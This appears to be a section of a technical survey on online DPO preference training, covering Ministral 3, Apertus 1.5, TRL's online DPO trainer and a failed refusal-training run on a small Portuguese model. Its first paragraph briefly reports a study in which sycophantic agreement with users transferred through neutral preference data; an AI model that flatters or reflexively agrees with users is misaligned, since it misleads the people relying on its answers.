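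This agrees with earlier evidence from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses helps much less than improving the chosen one. A large and a small model differ in many ways besides quality, and DPO doesn't separate the differences the developer wanted from the rest. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that one unwanted trait, a tendency to agree with the user, transferred through neutral preference data. In OAIF, both responses come from the same policy, so a fixed difference between two models can't transfer this way, though the judge's biases still can.

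### Ministral 3

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes another family of small models trained with online DPO, which Mistral AI released with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The policy writes two responses at a temperature of 0.7, as in the original loop. A model that Mistral trained to compare responses then estimates the probability that each one is better. Like the reward model in RLHF, this model can become less accurate as the policy changes.

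The developers kept the probabilities as soft labels, adjusted the reward model's temperature to make its confidence more accurate, and rescaled the loss to make it less sensitive to β. A response that got stuck in an endless loop automatically lost the comparison. They found online training especially useful against such loops. Apertus 1.5 70B also became less repetitive in its online stage.

Mistral first trained its instruction-following models to imitate a stronger model, Mistral Medium 3, and then trained them with online DPO, an order that earlier results suggested for small policies. For its reasoning models, Mistral used online DPO last, after GRPO, and removed the reasoning before the reward model scored the answer. Mistral reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than the SFT baseline or offline DPO.

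The table compares the sources of preference data in these releases.

| Model | Who wrote the responses | What decided the label | New pairs during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Pool of models, including its SFT baseline | GPT-4o | No |
| Olmo 3 (instruct) | Other models | Gap in ability for some pairs, a language model judge for others | No |
| Ministral 3 | Current policy | Trained pairwise reward model | Yes |
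| Apertus 1.5 8B | Current policy | Qwen3.6-27B | Yes |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 24 models, then current policy | Qwen3-235B, then Qwen3.6-27B | In the second stage |

### A small model that didn't change

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a failed attempt to train a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests by running DPO on pairs the model itself had generated. The training metrics were almost perfect, with a margin of 1.0 and accuracy near 100%, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests and none of four from its training data.

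A model trained with DPO can have a positive reward margin for a refusal over a harmful answer and still almost never write the refusal. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1.0 means that training made the refusal about 22,000 times more likely relative to the harmful answer. If the refusal was a billion times less likely than the harmful answer before training, the model would still almost never write it.

This training used a small fixed dataset, but the same thing could happen in online training, because a policy that never refuses gives the judge no refusal to choose, however many responses it generates. The developers used supervised fine-tuning on safe answers instead.

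### Software

TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face, includes an online DPO trainer, so developers don't have to write the training loop themselves. According to Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer*, the user supplies a policy, a set of prompts and either a pairwise judge or a reward model. The introductory example trains a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight GPUs.

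To check the code, Hugging Face trained three sizes of Pythia, an older open model, to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model to label the responses. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries with ones written by people, and the table shows how often it chose the models' summaries.

| Policy size | SFT baseline | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 21.0% | 42.2% | 54.2% |
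| 2.8B | 27.0% | 51.7% | 74.6% |
| 6.9B | 31.6% | 70.1% | 79.6% |

Online DPO scored higher at every size, by 10 to 23 points, but the exact figures depend on the evaluator. With GPT-4o mini, the 1B online policy scored 62.6% instead of 54.2%, and the 6.9B policy scored 74.2% instead of 79.6%.

In April 2025, users could import the trainer from TRL's main package, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows. By September 2026, Hugging Face had moved it to a separate area called trl.experimental. TRL's *A comprehensive library to post-train foundation models* warns that anything there may change or disappear in any release without notice.

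For Apertus, Xu and colleagues used their own version of verl, a reinforcement learning library, with separate software for generating responses and separate machines for the judge. They published this code and the offline preference pairs, so other developers can start from a training setup that has already run on a model with 70 billion parameters.
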